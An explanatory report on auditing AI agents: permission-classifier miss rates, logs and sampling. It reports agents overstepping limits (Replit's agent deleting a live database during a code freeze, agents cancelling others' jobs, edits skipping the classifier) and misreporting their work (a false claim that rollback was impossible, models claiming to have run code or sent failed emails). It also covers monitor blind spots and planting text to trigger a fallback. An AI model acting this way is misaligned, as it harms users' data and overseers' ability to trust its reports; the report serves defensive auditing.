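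The classifier blocked a larger share of both safe and unsafe actions when requests affected live systems than when they affected only low-impact targets. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 requests with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks.

Many of the dangerous changes never reached the classifier. In 93 of the 253 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. Often the agent couldn't find the usual command, so it opened the file that listed the stored items and removed the entries directly. Of the 93 edits, 51 touched unauthorised targets, and all 51 went through. Among the 160 actions that the classifier saw, it missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked (70.3%) and wrongly blocked 22 of the other 69 (31.9%).

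This weakness doesn't depend on an attacker or a devious agent, but the test's setup made it more likely to appear. Each project folder contained an editable file that controlled the jobs or services, and the normal command was sometimes missing. A team that manages its servers through configuration files has much more reason to worry than one whose projects hold only source code, where dangerous edits would be rarer.

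Another Claude model graded whether each action had stayed within the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. If the model was wrong as often in the decisions that weren't checked, about 30 labels in total would be in doubt. But the six disputed edits had either no clear target or an authorised one, so the main finding probably stands.

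The claim that the classifier misses precise actions more often than broad ones is less secure. The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, and Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to batch operations instead of checking each target. But the confidence intervals overlap (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%), although Ji and colleagues write that they don't. The mix of tasks also differed between the two groups.

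### How 17% and 81% can both be right

Unreviewed file edits explain only part of the difference between the two miss rates. Without them, AmPermBench's miss rate falls by about 11 points to 70.3%, which is still four times Anthropic's.

The rest probably comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents from ordinary work that somebody noticed and objected to. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that left the agent room to overstep, and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, so unless ownership appears in the conversation, it has no evidence that job-dev-4812-s belongs to someone else, and the cancellation looks like what the user asked for.

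Anthropic's account of its own misses fits this explanation. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Almost all the cases in AmPermBench depend on the scope of the user's consent, so one would expect a much higher miss rate there. Ji and colleagues themselves say the figures aren't directly comparable.

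A team therefore can't assume that either number applies to it. If a quarter of its dangerous actions resembled AmPermBench's and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, auto mode would miss about 33% of them. A team whose developers name exact targets could expect a miss rate nearer the lower number, while one that lets an agent clean up shared systems on vague instructions should plan for a rate nearer the higher number.

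The results also apply to the version tested in April, and the classifier has changed since. But the gap in coverage seems to have persisted. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October paper on approval systems for coding agents, notes that in Claude Code 2.1.288, file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier.

### Whether agents recognise the risk themselves

How much a classifier has to catch depends on how often the agent proposes dangerous actions. Agents can overstep even on ordinary requests. In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents given the same tidy-up request deleted an old settings file that was outside the task.

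AURA-Eval, whose risk factors appeared in the section on defining categories, tests whether agents anticipate such dangers. Shang and colleagues took 157 records of agents at work, stopped each one just before a risky decision, and altered one feature at a time to produce 1,249 test items. They asked 20 models for their next thought and action. Three of the most capable of those models then judged whether each action was safe, by majority vote. Replacing any judge from the same company as the model under test changed the share of actions rated safe by at most 2 percentage points.

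In some items the agent could do what the user asked without causing harm. In others, every way of carrying out the request would cause harm, so the agent had to ask, refuse or suggest something else. Shang and colleagues needed both kinds because an agent that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

| Share of actions judged unsafe | A safe way exists | No safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
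| Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general-purpose models that anyone can download | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models were better at choosing a safe method when one existed than at recognising that they shouldn't proceed when none did. Every scenario contains a risk by design, so these percentages don't show how often an agent's real calls are dangerous.

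Unsafe actions most commonly occurred when a model carried out a request without mentioning the risk. Models that described the danger usually acted more safely, but when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, spelled out the likely consequences, about half of its actions were still unsafe. An agent's written awareness of a risk is therefore a poor substitute for an outside check. The evidence on awareness is also weaker than the evidence on actions, because human annotators agreed less often about whether a model had recognised a risk than about whether its action was safe.

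Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and changed the scenario so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. The model's action became unsafe in 45 of them. In one example, models sent customers' personal data outside the company only after the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable. Some of the 45 may have become unsafe more because the situation changed than because the model behaved differently, since an action that is safe when someone will review it can be unsafe when nobody will. Either way, a base rate of unsafe actions measured while people approve each action may be too low for the same agent running unattended.

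To check the grading, Shang and colleagues compared a panel of five models with human annotators. The panel agreed with the annotators on 66 of 84 safety labels (78.6%, with an interval of 69% to 86%). The three judges that scored the results did about as well as the five across all the kinds of label checked. This level of agreement is good enough to support the large differences in the table, but not to rank models a few points apart. The test also covers only the next step, so it doesn't show whether an agent would notice its mistake one step later or build on it.

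### What a published error rate must state

A miss rate on its own can't tell a relying party what to expect. To be usable, it needs to come with:

- **The counts in all four cells**, with an interval. A reader can then calculate any other rate and see how few cases a percentage rests on. Even a test with no misses in 300 dangerous actions is compatible with a true miss rate of 1%.
- **The false positive rate for the same version at the same settings.** Otherwise a developer can report fewer misses by blocking more of everything.
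- **The actions covered.** The developer should report one rate for all actions and another for those the classifier examined, as Ji and colleagues did, and name any kind of action that skips the check.
- **How someone decided which actions were dangerous**, including who decided, by what rule, and how often two people agreed.
- **Where the cases came from**, and whether the developer had used them to tune the classifier.
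- **The version, model, settings and date.**
- **The base rate**, or a range of plausible ones, so that readers can estimate how many blocks will be right.
- **Who ran and paid for the test, and whether outsiders can repeat it.** Ji and colleagues published their code and requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* describes tests by vendors such as Anthropic as covering one agent on a closed set.

A developer can fit most of this into a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "We tested version 3.2 at default settings in June, on shell commands from customers' sessions that we had not used in development. Two outside engineers labelled the commands and agreed on 94% of them. The classifier missed 102 of 600 dangerous commands (17%, 95% interval 14% to 20%) and blocked 40 of 10,000 harmless ones. It does not check file edits. We estimate that between 1 and 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous,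 so most blocks will be false alarms."

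## Finding wrong labels and false reports in use

Published error rates come from other people's tests, so a team whose agent is already in use has to find its own wrong labels. Wrong "safe" labels are the hardest to notice. Six checks help, and their order matters because the later ones use the log that the first one creates.

| Check | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log the label, the reason and the observed effect | None by itself | Anything that happens outside the log |
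| Compare the label with the effect | "Read-only" calls that changed something | Leaks, delayed effects, and changes the user never agreed to |
| Re-review a random sample of actions labelled safe | Common false negatives, including kinds nobody expected | Rare ones, and any that the reviewer also gets wrong |
| Seed known cases | Misses of known kinds, and sudden drops in performance | Kinds nobody thought to seed |
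| Study disagreements between classifiers | Errors that only one classifier makes | Errors they share |
| Repeat after any change of model, tool or rules | Labels and error rates that have gone out of date | Slow changes in what users ask for |

### What the log has to contain

Before each call runs, the application should log the call with its arguments, the label, who or what assigned the label and why, and the versions of the classifier, tool and rules. Afterwards, it should add what changed to the same entry. In the shared folder case, an entry might read, "Duplicate finder on Team folder. Label: read-only, from the tool's developer, unchecked. Effect: 40 files deleted." The team can use the recorded reason to work out what to repair. Here the application trusted an unchecked annotation, which needs a different fix from a classifier that misread the user's request.

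Evidence of an action's effect has to come from the system that the action changed, such as the file store's version history, the database's own log or the mail server's list of sent messages. A tool's reply is weaker evidence because it won't include an undeclared side effect. The agent's summary is weaker still. The agent also shouldn't have permission to edit the log.

A log that covers only the actions the classifier examined leaves out many others. Most edits to project files, for example, skip auto mode's classifier. The log should include such actions and mark them "not reviewed", so that nobody later counts them as approved.

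### Comparing the label with the effect

A program can make this comparison on every call and raise an alarm whenever something changes during a call labelled read-only. It would have caught the duplicate finder on its first run, when the company could probably still have restored the files. The comparison works whether the developer overlooked a line of code, shipped an update without changing the label, or lied.

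Colleagues may change the same folder at the same time, so the monitoring program should check which changes came from the account the agent uses. The program also detects changes only in the systems it monitors. Shi and colleagues' PDF converter, which secretly uploaded files to an outside service, would pass a check that monitors the folder but not the network. An upload that causes damage at the next automated build would also pass, unless someone traces the damage back to the earlier call.

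Comparing labels with effects does not catch errors about consent. If an agent labels a call as deleting a branch and the call deletes that branch, the label matches the effect even if the user meant a different branch. Finding that mistake requires reading the user's request.

### Sampling the actions labelled safe

A person should re-review a random sample of the actions labelled safe, preferably without seeing the original reason, which might sway the verdict. If a share *p* of these actions is wrongly labelled, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 299, that is just under 5%. A reviewer who checks about 300 actions and finds no errors can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. More generally, if a sample of *n* actions contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

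Allowing one error requires a larger sample. The chance of finding at most one error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and at *p* = 1% this drops below 5% only when *n* reaches 473. The team should fix the sample size in advance. If it checks 299, finds one error and continues to 473 in the hope of finding no more, it has given itself two chances to pass. A system with a true error rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

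The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise four in five, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.25%.

Even a correct 1% limit may be of little use, because it applies to the share of safe-labelled actions that are dangerous, not to the false negative rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, 10 of them dangerous, the classifier blocks 8 dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones. That leaves two dangerous calls among the 9,952 allowed, or 0.02%. A random sample of 300 allowed calls has only about a 6% chance of including either. If the classifier had missed all ten, the share would still be only 0.1%, and the sample would probably still contain none of them.

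Teams can improve their chances of finding dangerous calls by sampling more heavily where errors would do the most harm. Suppose 500 of the allowed calls made irreversible changes, and both dangerous calls are among them. Reviewing 300 of those 500 gives about an 84% chance of finding at least one. The team should choose the group by logged effects, because choosing by label would leave out the mislabelled calls it is looking for. It should also review a smaller sample of the other calls, since the results from this group don't apply to them.

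Reviewing blocked actions is much easier, because there are only 48, and it shows how many blocks were false alarms. It can't reveal false negatives, because those are actions the classifier allowed. If a second month had the same 48 blocks, 8 of them correct, but 50 dangerous calls instead of 10, the classifier would have missed 42 instead of 2, and reviewing the blocks would not reveal the difference.

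### Seeded cases and second opinions

When dangerous actions are too rare to sample, a team can test the classifier on planted calls. The team already knows each call's correct label and makes sure that none of the calls can run, as Anthropic's vendor did when it inserted dangerous commands into testers' sessions. The planted calls should include harmless ones that look alarming, so that the test also counts false alarms. The team should also add a few known errors to the sample that human reviewers check, to measure how many the reviewers catch.

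Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, planted realistic mistakes for a related purpose, to test whether models could find them in long records of agents' work. They started from harmless records, chose one to three points for a mistake, rewrote the action or report at each point, and regenerated the rest so that the consequences followed. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidates. They unanimously accepted 685 and rejected 131, and only unanimously accepted records could enter the test set. This makes the labels dependable but removes the borderline cases, so a classifier's score on such a set probably overstates its accuracy.

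A second classifier can pick out calls that a person should review, provided it is reasonably accurate itself. Wang and colleagues ran six safety models on their records without adapting them to the task. One, Qwen3Guard-8B, labelled nearly every record safe, and another, AgentDoG-Qwen-7B, labelled nearly every record unsafe. Those two would disagree about almost every record, so a team would learn very little from reviewing their disagreements.

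When two classifiers check the same calls, the overlap between their catches gives a rough estimate of how many dangerous calls both missed. Suppose one catches 20 dangerous calls, the other catches 16, and 8 of these are the same calls. The second classifier then caught 40% of the first's catches. If it also catches 40% of all dangerous calls, there are about 40 in total (16 / 0.4). Together the two caught 28, so they missed an estimated 12. The true number is probably higher, because classifiers built on similar models tend to miss the same things.

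All these results hold only until the model, a tool or the wording of a rule changes. Any such change can alter labels, as when Anthropic's default rules stopped blocking uploads to a project's main branch. The team should run the old and new versions on the same seeded cases and read the ones whose label changed, because new mistakes can offset repaired ones and leave the overall rate unchanged. After a tool update, it should also repeat the test on a folder of copies. If a supplier can change a model without notice, it is sensible to run the seeded cases every week.

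### What Replit's agent said, and what happened

Many teams would find it simpler to ask the agent what it did. The best-known example of what happens when people do this is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nothing was supposed to change. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that NDTV reproduces that the agent had "deleted data from the production database".

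The agent's other statements hold up less well.

| What the agent said | Other evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the database without permission during a freeze | Masad confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin says he had ordered the freeze | Supported |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | Lemkin's company repeats the figures without explaining how it checked them | Plausible |
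| Rollback was impossible, and every version of the database was gone | The rollback worked | False |
| It "panicked" after seeing empty query results | None outside the agent's own words | Unsupported |

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the post in which Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, states that a rollback includes "any database changes", so anyone who consulted it could have predicted this. According to Neon, which supplies the technology behind the feature, Replit had launched snapshots of both code and data in May, two months before the deletion.

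It is not clear that the agent tried to hide the deletion. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from Lemkin's company SaaStr, describes an attempt to conceal it, and many headlines called it a cover-up. Lemkin did complain that the agent was inventing data and reports and lying about a software test, but TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates that post to 17 July, the day before he reported the deletion. When he asked about the deletion itself, the agent admitted it. The agent's false statement about rollback then made the damage look worse than it was, which seems inconsistent with trying to hide it.

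Masad gave a more ordinary explanation, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If so, the agent made a claim about rollback with no basis for it. The agent may still have concealed the deletion before Lemkin asked. Comparing the database's log with every message the agent sent between the deletion and his question would show whether it did. The press accounts are based on Lemkin's posts and screenshots and on Masad's statement, in which he promised a full investigation.

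The admission is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models tend to go along with what a user appears to believe. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" That question already contained everything the agent would have to admit. When asked to rate the severity of its behaviour, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100. Masad confirmed the deletion, but without his statement or a log, an investigator should have asked "what changed in the database since yesterday?" and then checked the answer.

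SaaStr writes that the false claim that rollback was impossible nearly prevented the recovery, since people who believe their data is gone may stop looking for it or overwrite the copy they could have restored. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim (*AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure*, 2025). A false assurance that everything can be restored would be at least as harmful. Whoever runs the backups is the person to ask about either claim.

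Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and giving the agent access to the documentation. The separation does more than the documentation to prevent another deletion. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which the agent could ignore, and SaaStr maintains that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr also admits that it hadn't realised its preview and live versions shared a database.

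### Error, unsupported claim or deception

Three different faults can produce the same false sentence in a report, and each takes different evidence to establish. People often call all false reports lies, as Lemkin did.

An **error** is a statement that doesn't match what happened. A reviewer can establish an error with only the statement and a reliable record of the action's effect. The agent may have had good grounds for the statement, for example if a mail tool reported success and the message later bounced.

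An **unsupported claim** is one for which the agent had no adequate grounds, whether or not it is true. Proving this requires everything the agent had received before making the claim, including tool results and documents. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent looked up a hotel's address, received only an error message, and gave the user a street and number anyway.

Labeling a false report as **deception** requires evidence that the agent had information showing the claim was false and made it anyway to create a false belief. A contradiction in the record isn't enough. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose email tool returns a failure and who tells the user that the message was sent. The agent may have lost track of the result in a long session. Stronger evidence would be written reasoning in which the agent mentions the failure and decides to hide it, or repeated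 trials in which it misreports failures only when honesty would be to its disadvantage. Even written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

On the public evidence, the rollback claim was an error and very probably an unsupported claim. Nothing published shows that it was deception.

The cause of a false report matters less to the person relying on it than to whoever has to fix the system. Missing documentation, poor tracking of results and a habit of deceiving people need different remedies, but all three misinform the user. An application can prevent many false reports by writing the factual part of the summary itself from the log ("1 message attempted, 0 delivered") and letting the agent add comments underneath.

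### How often agents misreport their work

OpenAI measured false reports in its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. One test gave models coding tasks with an essential part that they couldn't complete, then checked whether they admitted it. OpenAI's older model o3 behaved deceptively in about 47% of cases and GPT-5's reasoning version in about 17%. In conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, an automated monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The rates were higher in the coding test largely because impossible tasks give models more opportunity to report falsely than most ordinary requests do. OpenAI's definition of deception also covers answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning, so the figures aren't only about actions.

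Transluce, an outside research laboratory, reached a similar conclusion about o3 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025. Transluce described the model claiming to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, and defending the claim when users questioned it. Transluce did not estimate how often this happens in normal use.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published by OpenAI researchers in December 2025, proposes a remedy: training models to admit their failures. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, the reward for this report depends only on its honesty, and nothing the model admits there lowers the reward for the original answer. This is meant to remove the incentive to hide a shortcut.

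The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-5, using tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model behaved well, so the rate of failure to confess was higher among cases where it behaved badly. The method doesn't stop the bad behaviour. According to the researchers, many failures to confess occurred because the model didn't recognise that it had done anything wrong.

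This last limit matters most for auditing. An honest confession can't include a mistake the agent doesn't know it made, and Replit's agent had apparently never seen the documentation on rollback. Confessions still help auditors choose, with little effort, which records to read first, but a confession that reports no problems is not a reason to remove a record from the random sample.

### Finding the faulty step in a long record

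Once a team knows that a run went wrong, it has to find the mistake. The visible damage may come many steps later, as when an agent misreads a failed lookup at step 4 and emails the wrong person at step 20. Reading every record in full is slow, so several groups have tested whether models can find the mistake.

Wang and colleagues assembled 596 records averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent and any harm comes from its own mistakes. Their main comparison uses the 536 synthetic records. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses faults or reports faults that aren't there.

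| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the record is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the faulty steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name the kind of fault, out of 5 | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find them and name the kind of fault, out of 12 | 36.7 | 73.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the first three tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on the last. Changing how much the Claude models could reason moved the best scores by less than two points.

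The step scores are generous because a model gets credit for naming any step within three of the right one, a window of up to seven steps in a record that averages 24. For a single fault in the middle of such a record, a random guess would succeed about 29% of the time. People did far better than the models with the same allowance, so the task is feasible. But these people had trained on the labelling rules alongside the annotators, and an engineer new to the scheme would probably score lower.

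The 12-way naming score matters less to a team that only wants to know where to start reading. A model that points to roughly the right part of the record saves time even if it gives the wrong reason. The team shouldn't treat its output as final, because the model will also miss faults that a person would find.

Models did worse when they saw only the beginning of a record. Wang and colleagues cut unsafe records off just after the first risky action, mixed them with an equal number of harmless beginnings, and asked the models whether anything had gone wrong yet. The best score was 64.4, and the general-purpose models tended to answer "safe". The two sets differ in their mix of cases, so the drop from 80.3 isn't an exact measure of the effect of cutting records short, but it suggests that models rely partly on consequences that appear later. A monitor that does well on finished records may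 therefore be much less useful for stopping a run in progress.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the Shanghai laboratory's successor to AgentDoG, uses small models to classify a whole record as safe or unsafe and assign the same three kinds of label. The models help to sort incidents, but they don't give a step number, so someone else has to find the relevant step.

The laboratory tested them on ATBench, a set of 1,000 records that are about half safe and half unsafe and average nine turns. The main version, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), correctly classified 72.4% of records as safe or unsafe, close to the 73.7% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. On unsafe records, it correctly identified the source of the risk in 75.2% of cases and the harm in 62.9%, but the way the agent failed in only 27.5%. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 33.6%, 30.2% and 13.5%. The small model had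 an advantage here because the laboratory trained it on records built around the same categories with an extension of the method that produced ATBench.

A second version, trained to do both jobs at once, reached 78.4% accuracy on safety by raising fewer false alarms than the main version. It is arguably the worse choice for an auditor, because it missed about 24% of the unsafe records, while the main version missed about 20%. It also named how the agent failed in only 9.5% of cases.

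Accuracy can be even more misleading when most records are unsafe. About 75% of the synthetic records in Wang and colleagues' set are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score about 75%, higher than the 73% scored by the earlier AgentDoG-Qwen-7B.

A team can often find false reports without using a model. Each time the agent claims to have sent, saved, deleted or tested something, a program can look for the matching log entry and mark the first claim that has no entry or contradicts it. This can catch a claim about an email that was never sent and identify the exact step where the agent made it. The program can't check claims about things the log doesn't record, such as whether a rollback is possible. Lemkin needed the documentation to check that claim.

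## Telling users what state the system is in

A user can check an agent's claim that it sent an email by looking in the outbox. It is much harder to check which model wrote an answer, or whether a safeguard weakened it, because often only the provider knows. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a model whose safeguards could, without notice, give users less capable help than they had asked for. OpenAI hadn't finished building its notices, and Anthropic had decided that one of its safeguards would have none.

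### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing notices

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules. Classifiers monitored the model's traffic for signs of an attack, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. At the time of that explanation, only the latest test version of OpenAI's command-line program displayed a notice, and the company expected to add notices to its other products within days. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had warned on 5 February that people doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations", but didn't mention that a different model might answer them.

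One customer discovered the switch by turning on detailed logs, which named GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, the customer describes using the model since the morning of 12 February and finding it much slower in the afternoon, with a "very different feeling". According to a later comment, the switch happened again even after identity verification.

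Speed was a poor clue to which model was running. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user estimated that the new model was itself about three times slower than the previous one, so someone judging by speed could have mistaken either model for the other. A member of the same forum suspected OpenAI of testing different models on its customers, a kind of theory people form when nobody tells them why a product has changed.

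The number of users OpenAI wrongly flagged is unknown. OpenAI says only that it expected to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones. Complaints can't be used to work out the number, because users who didn't notice anything wouldn't have complained.

The share of traffic affected is also a poor measure of how many people a safeguard affects, or how badly. At the time, OpenAI applied many of its checks to whole accounts, but planned to check single requests instead in most cases. If account-level checks send 0.1% of traffic to the older model, roughly one account in a thousand may lose the newer model. If request-level checks send the same share, every user could get one weaker answer in a thousand.

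### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to extract a model's reasoning, which could help train a rival). When a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, Anthropic's apps passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

A fourth safeguard covered requests for help developing frontier models, such as designing training infrastructure. According to the original system card, Anthropic's safety document for the launch, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a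 small amount of extra training.

The customer who caught OpenAI's switch had a log with the other model's name in it. Fable 5's users would have had no such evidence, because the model didn't change and a log would have recorded "Fable 5" for both full-strength and weakened answers.

Other launch documents made the practice harder to discover. According to the launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. The performance claim couldn't be true of a session the hidden safeguard had weakened. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, the launch-day developer guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), listed the three visible categories but not the hidden fourth. A developer who followed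 it carefully would have assumed that any answer that wasn't refused was unrestricted.

Anthropic reversed the decision within about two days and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programs would receive a reason for each refusal.

At launch, the original system card forecast that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which the company revised on 11 June to describe the visible safeguard, no longer includes this forecast.

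Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests and accounted for all the affected traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to at least 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they each sent ten times the average, the share would have been at least 3%. A laboratory working on model training might therefore have encountered the safeguard every day, even though almost nobody else would have.

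### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent precautions. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it launch quickly with "very few false positives".

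The argument about probing has some merit. A user who receives a notice after every blocked request can reword the request until no notice appears. To stop this, the provider has to widen the classifier to catch the rewordings, which also blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately set to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Visible safeguards did produce some absurd results. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade. When Anthropic made the fourth safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

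Hiding the safeguard might not have stopped the rivals Anthropic had in mind. A well-funded laboratory would know about the safeguard, because Anthropic had announced it, and could give the same tasks to Fable 5 and an older model to see whether Fable 5 did suspiciously badly. A graduate student would be much less likely to pay for the comparison, so the secrecy probably worked best against the people Anthropic was least worried about.

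Critics feared that the safeguard would spoil research, particularly public-interest AI research and attempts to measure the model's abilities. Suppose an academic tests whether Fable 5 can design a training pipeline, and the safeguard weakens half the answers. The published score would not describe any real model, and it would understate Fable 5's ability at work Anthropic considered dangerous. If the safeguard had visibly blocked those answers instead, she would have lost some data but known which results to discard.

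Users also have no way to appeal when a safeguard is hidden. Someone who gets a poor answer will blame the model or her own prompt, and won't report an error she doesn't know about. This weakens Anthropic's claim of very few false positives, since the people best placed to contradict it couldn't have known the safeguard had affected them. Anthropic could have reviewed a sample itself, but outsiders would have had to trust the result.

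The loss of trust spread well beyond the 0.03% of traffic affected. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote on Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He noted that Anthropic already had visible classifiers for the other areas and asked why this one was different. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case of people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Lambert praised the quick reversal but said it didn't fully restore trust.

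Some of the criticism was about the restriction itself and would apply equally to a visible one. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review posted on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether safety or competition, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake. That seems right, but users should still know the motive, and Anthropic has been ambiguous about it. The revised system card justifies the safeguard by the risks of faster AI development, while one of its headings calls the original version "competitive use safeguards".

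### Whether the system card was disclosure enough

Anthropic did disclose the practice on page 13 of the system card, including the methods and the expected scale, so critics could object within hours. If it had written nothing, the safeguard might have run for months before they could object.

But few users will read a general disclosure, and those who do will learn only that some answers are weaker than they look. They need to know whether the answer in front of them is one of those. Without that, a researcher who works on training infrastructure has to doubt every answer or ignore the warning, and most people will ignore it.

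A general statement is enough for facts that apply to everyone, such as that classifiers read every request. A user needs more than that when the system treats her request differently and knowing this would change what she does. She might use another model, check the work more carefully, or leave the result out of her study. By that standard, the hidden safeguard was misreporting by omission, even though Anthropic had disclosed the policy. OpenAI's missing notices had the same effect on users, although OpenAI never meant to hide the switch for long.

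### Anthropic's later practice

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how the company's current models handle a flagged request. The user gets a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the response names the model that answered. That less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same fallback if the original request is still in the conversation.

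Users can turn off automatic switching. The classifiers keep running, but a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This setting is better for measuring a model's performance, because a pause leaves a visible gap in the results instead of mixing in another model's. However, a long job that nobody is watching could stay paused all night.

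When a request is flagged as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, the system blocks it instead of falling back to another model. Requests to Opus 5.5 about frontier model development now fall back to Opus 5, and users see the same notice as for other fallbacks.

Something the user didn't type may have set off the classifier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks also cover memory, files, search results and content from connected services. A biologist might see the model switch after a harmless question because an old paper in her folder mentions a toxin. In principle, an attacker could plant alarming text in a file to make an agent switch to a weaker model.

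By default, programs that use Anthropic's models directly get no fallback to another model. The program receives a refusal and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The refusal arrives with the web's standard success code, so a program that checks only that code will treat it as an ordinary answer. Developers can choose to have Anthropic retry the request on another model, and the response then names the model that answered.

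Even so, developers can easily miss a fallback. Bricken and colleagues explain that the response marks the point where the model switches, but that later turns in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model without a marker. The reliable evidence is a usage record that lists each model that worked on the turn. A company that records only the model it requested will attribute Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. If several agents share a session, only the one whose request triggered the block moves to the weaker model, so a single "current model" indicator for the whole session would be wrong.

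Anthropic's billing rules give users a little information about error rates. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model had produced any output. It now charges for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, but not in its other categories. It gives two reasons: charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and these categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Charging is fairer where mistakes are rare, and charging for each attempt can discourage probing without hiding anything. But the help pages give only this ranking, not the rates, so a biologist who pays for a mistaken block can't tell how rare such mistakes are.

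### What to disclose, when and to whom

The two cases and the later practice point to six disclosures, whatever the law may also require.

| What to disclose | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|
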